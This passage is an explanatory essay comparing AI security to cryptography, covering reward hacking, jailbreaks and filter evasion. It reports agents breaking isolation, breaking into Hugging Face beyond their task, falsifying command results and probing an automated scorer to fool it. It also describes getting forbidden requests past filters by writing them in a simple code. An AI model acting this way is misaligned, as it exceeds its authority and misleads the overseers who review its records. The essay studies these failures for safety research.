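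This wide range suggests that reward hacking is not an inevitable result of training on scores. But a rate of zero on one benchmark is limited reassurance. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five other sets of tests and found that rates generally rose from one model release to the next before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It presents this as a description of those releases, not a fixed property of the models, because the rates also depend on the loopholes in each test.

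Reward hacking is hard to measure. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), researchers often have another AI model read an agent's reasoning afterward and judge whether it cheated. Impossible tasks give clearer evidence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, and told them not to bypass the tests. Every correct solution fails that test, so an agent that passes all the tests must have done something other than solve the problem. This evidence is nearly as good as a codebreaker's decrypted message, but the method works only for tasks with an exact right answer.

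### When people attack the model

The comparison with codebreaking fits best when people attack a finished model. They choose inputs to a fixed system, try to make it fail, and learn from each attempt. Researchers have published many defenses against such inputs, but these have often failed under adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Adaptive testing applies Kerckhoffs's principle to AI, and it is much harder to pass than a test that uses only older attacks.

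In *Cryptography and AI*, the cryptographer Vaikuntanathan gives a mathematical example of the difference. Programmers often compress long lists of numbers by a random rule that roughly preserves the distances between them. The method almost never fails on lists chosen without knowledge of the rule. But if the rule turns a pair (x, y) into x + 2y, anyone who knows it can find two different inputs, such as (0, 0) and (2, −1), that both become 0. Tests on random inputs would almost never reveal such a pair.

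He also lists attacks on filters, which are separate programs that screen what goes into or comes out of a model. In one, researchers got forbidden requests past the safeguards of commercial models by writing them in a simple code. Another result, a theoretical one, shows how messages can get past any filter less powerful than the model. This is a serious limitation because developers want filters to use little compute.

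Cryptographers and AI researchers use "break" for failures of very different sizes. Cryptographers count the best attack on full AES-128 as a theoretical break, although it is only about four times faster than trying every key. An attack that breaks an AI model's defense usually works on a large share of attempts. Many developers would be pleased if a jailbreak succeeded only once in 100 tries, but a cipher that fell to one guess in 100 would have less than seven bits of security.

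The numbers aren't fully comparable, because one jailbreak may yield only one bad answer, while one key can expose all the messages encrypted with it. A company that runs its own model can also limit how often each user tries. Codebreakers who have recorded a message face no such limit, and neither do people who have downloaded a model.

### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In one recent case, AI agents acted much like codebreakers although nobody had told them to attack their evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each had to retrieve a secret string from a program by exploiting one specified flaw. The test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be exploited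 that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The agents already knew how to produce the secret strings. But they expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject any string obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to learn how to fool it. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 had expressed interest in getting information about the scorer or access to it. About 7 percent of some 1,300 transcripts contained falsified command results, all apparently made as small trials.

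The agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist. OpenAI had not set up the scorer to read the records, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they already had. A codebreaker can usually test a guess against a real ciphertext, but these agents put days of work into an obstacle they had inferred from a published paper about the test.

Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. However, it found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to deceive people. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

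These findings show that capable models can search for ways around their developer's restrictions without being told to. Pope's remark about ChatGPT may have been accurate in 2023, but it doesn't describe these agents. The findings are much weaker evidence about what goals training had given the agents, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behavior arose. The agents may have learned to pursue a passing score by any means, or they may have been following one another's lead. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer, which is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. An OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations.

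About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the figures don't carry over to other models. METR also had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they made mistakes. It didn't check the analysis of motives in detail. Still, the problem went beyond one test. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

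Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that six months earlier, a typical case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Cotra felt that this incident was more than halfway from there to AI taking over. METR's findings can't support so precise a judgment, since nobody knows how agents that try to fool a scorer would behave if they wanted to fool people. But Cotra also points out that people review the same records the agents were learning to falsify, so a technique meant for the scorer could mislead a person too.

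### Searches that nobody should run

In MIRI's 2017 dialogue, Yudkowsky answers the objection that an AI's developers have no enemy. He argues that they should never run a search that will hurt them if it finds something. If a system would do harm given enough power, its designers have already made a mistake, and adding barriers so that the search comes up empty doesn't correct it. He would rather have a system use only methods an operator has approved than avoid a list of forbidden ones.

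The July incident fits this description. Agents with large budgets and impossible tasks were looking for any way to pass, and OpenAI was relying on isolation to keep them from finding anything harmful. Better isolation would have helped, but Yudkowsky's principle also suggests changing what the agents were looking for, for example by giving full credit for correctly reporting that a task is impossible.

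The principle is hard to follow strictly, because training on any imperfect score is a search that does some harm if it finds the imperfection. A strict reading would rule out the reward models that Gao and his co-authors studied. A list of approved methods also has limits, because an agent could combine permitted steps in a way nobody foresaw. The triple handshake attack on TLS, for example, used only features that the standard allowed.

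Pope and Yudkowsky agree on more than their tone suggests. Pope wants developers to avoid creating hostile systems in the first place, and says Yudkowsky wants the same but thinks it is much harder than Pope does. Broken ciphers can't show how hard it is, because cipher designers have never been able to shape what their attackers want.

### Which premises survive

The evidence from training supports the premise that a strong search finds flaws the designers missed, but it doesn't show that patching never ends. Developers can correct the score between rounds, and some models have low rates of reward hacking. Wang and colleagues warn that a model and the system that scores it can adapt to each other and settle on shared blind spots, so a falling rate might mean only that the scorer misses more of the hacking. Independent checks that developers never use in training would help distinguish this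 from a real decline. None of these experiments tests the premise that a design holds up only if there is a simple argument for its safety.

The idea that capable AI agents search for ways around their restrictions at work is no longer only hypothetical, but one incident can't show how common this behavior is or whether better training would remove it. Developers should design tests and barriers as if the agents knew how these worked, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires for ciphers. Developers also have advantages over a cipher's designer because they can retrain the agents or shut them down.

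When people attack a model, the premises that designers miss flaws and have poor foresight hold about as well as they do for ciphers. So far, each round of patches has left more attacks to find. A designer who needs a strong cipher can use AES, but developers have no comparably strong model to switch to. Until they do, they have to assume that some attacks will succeed, and they have to limit what a compromised model can access.
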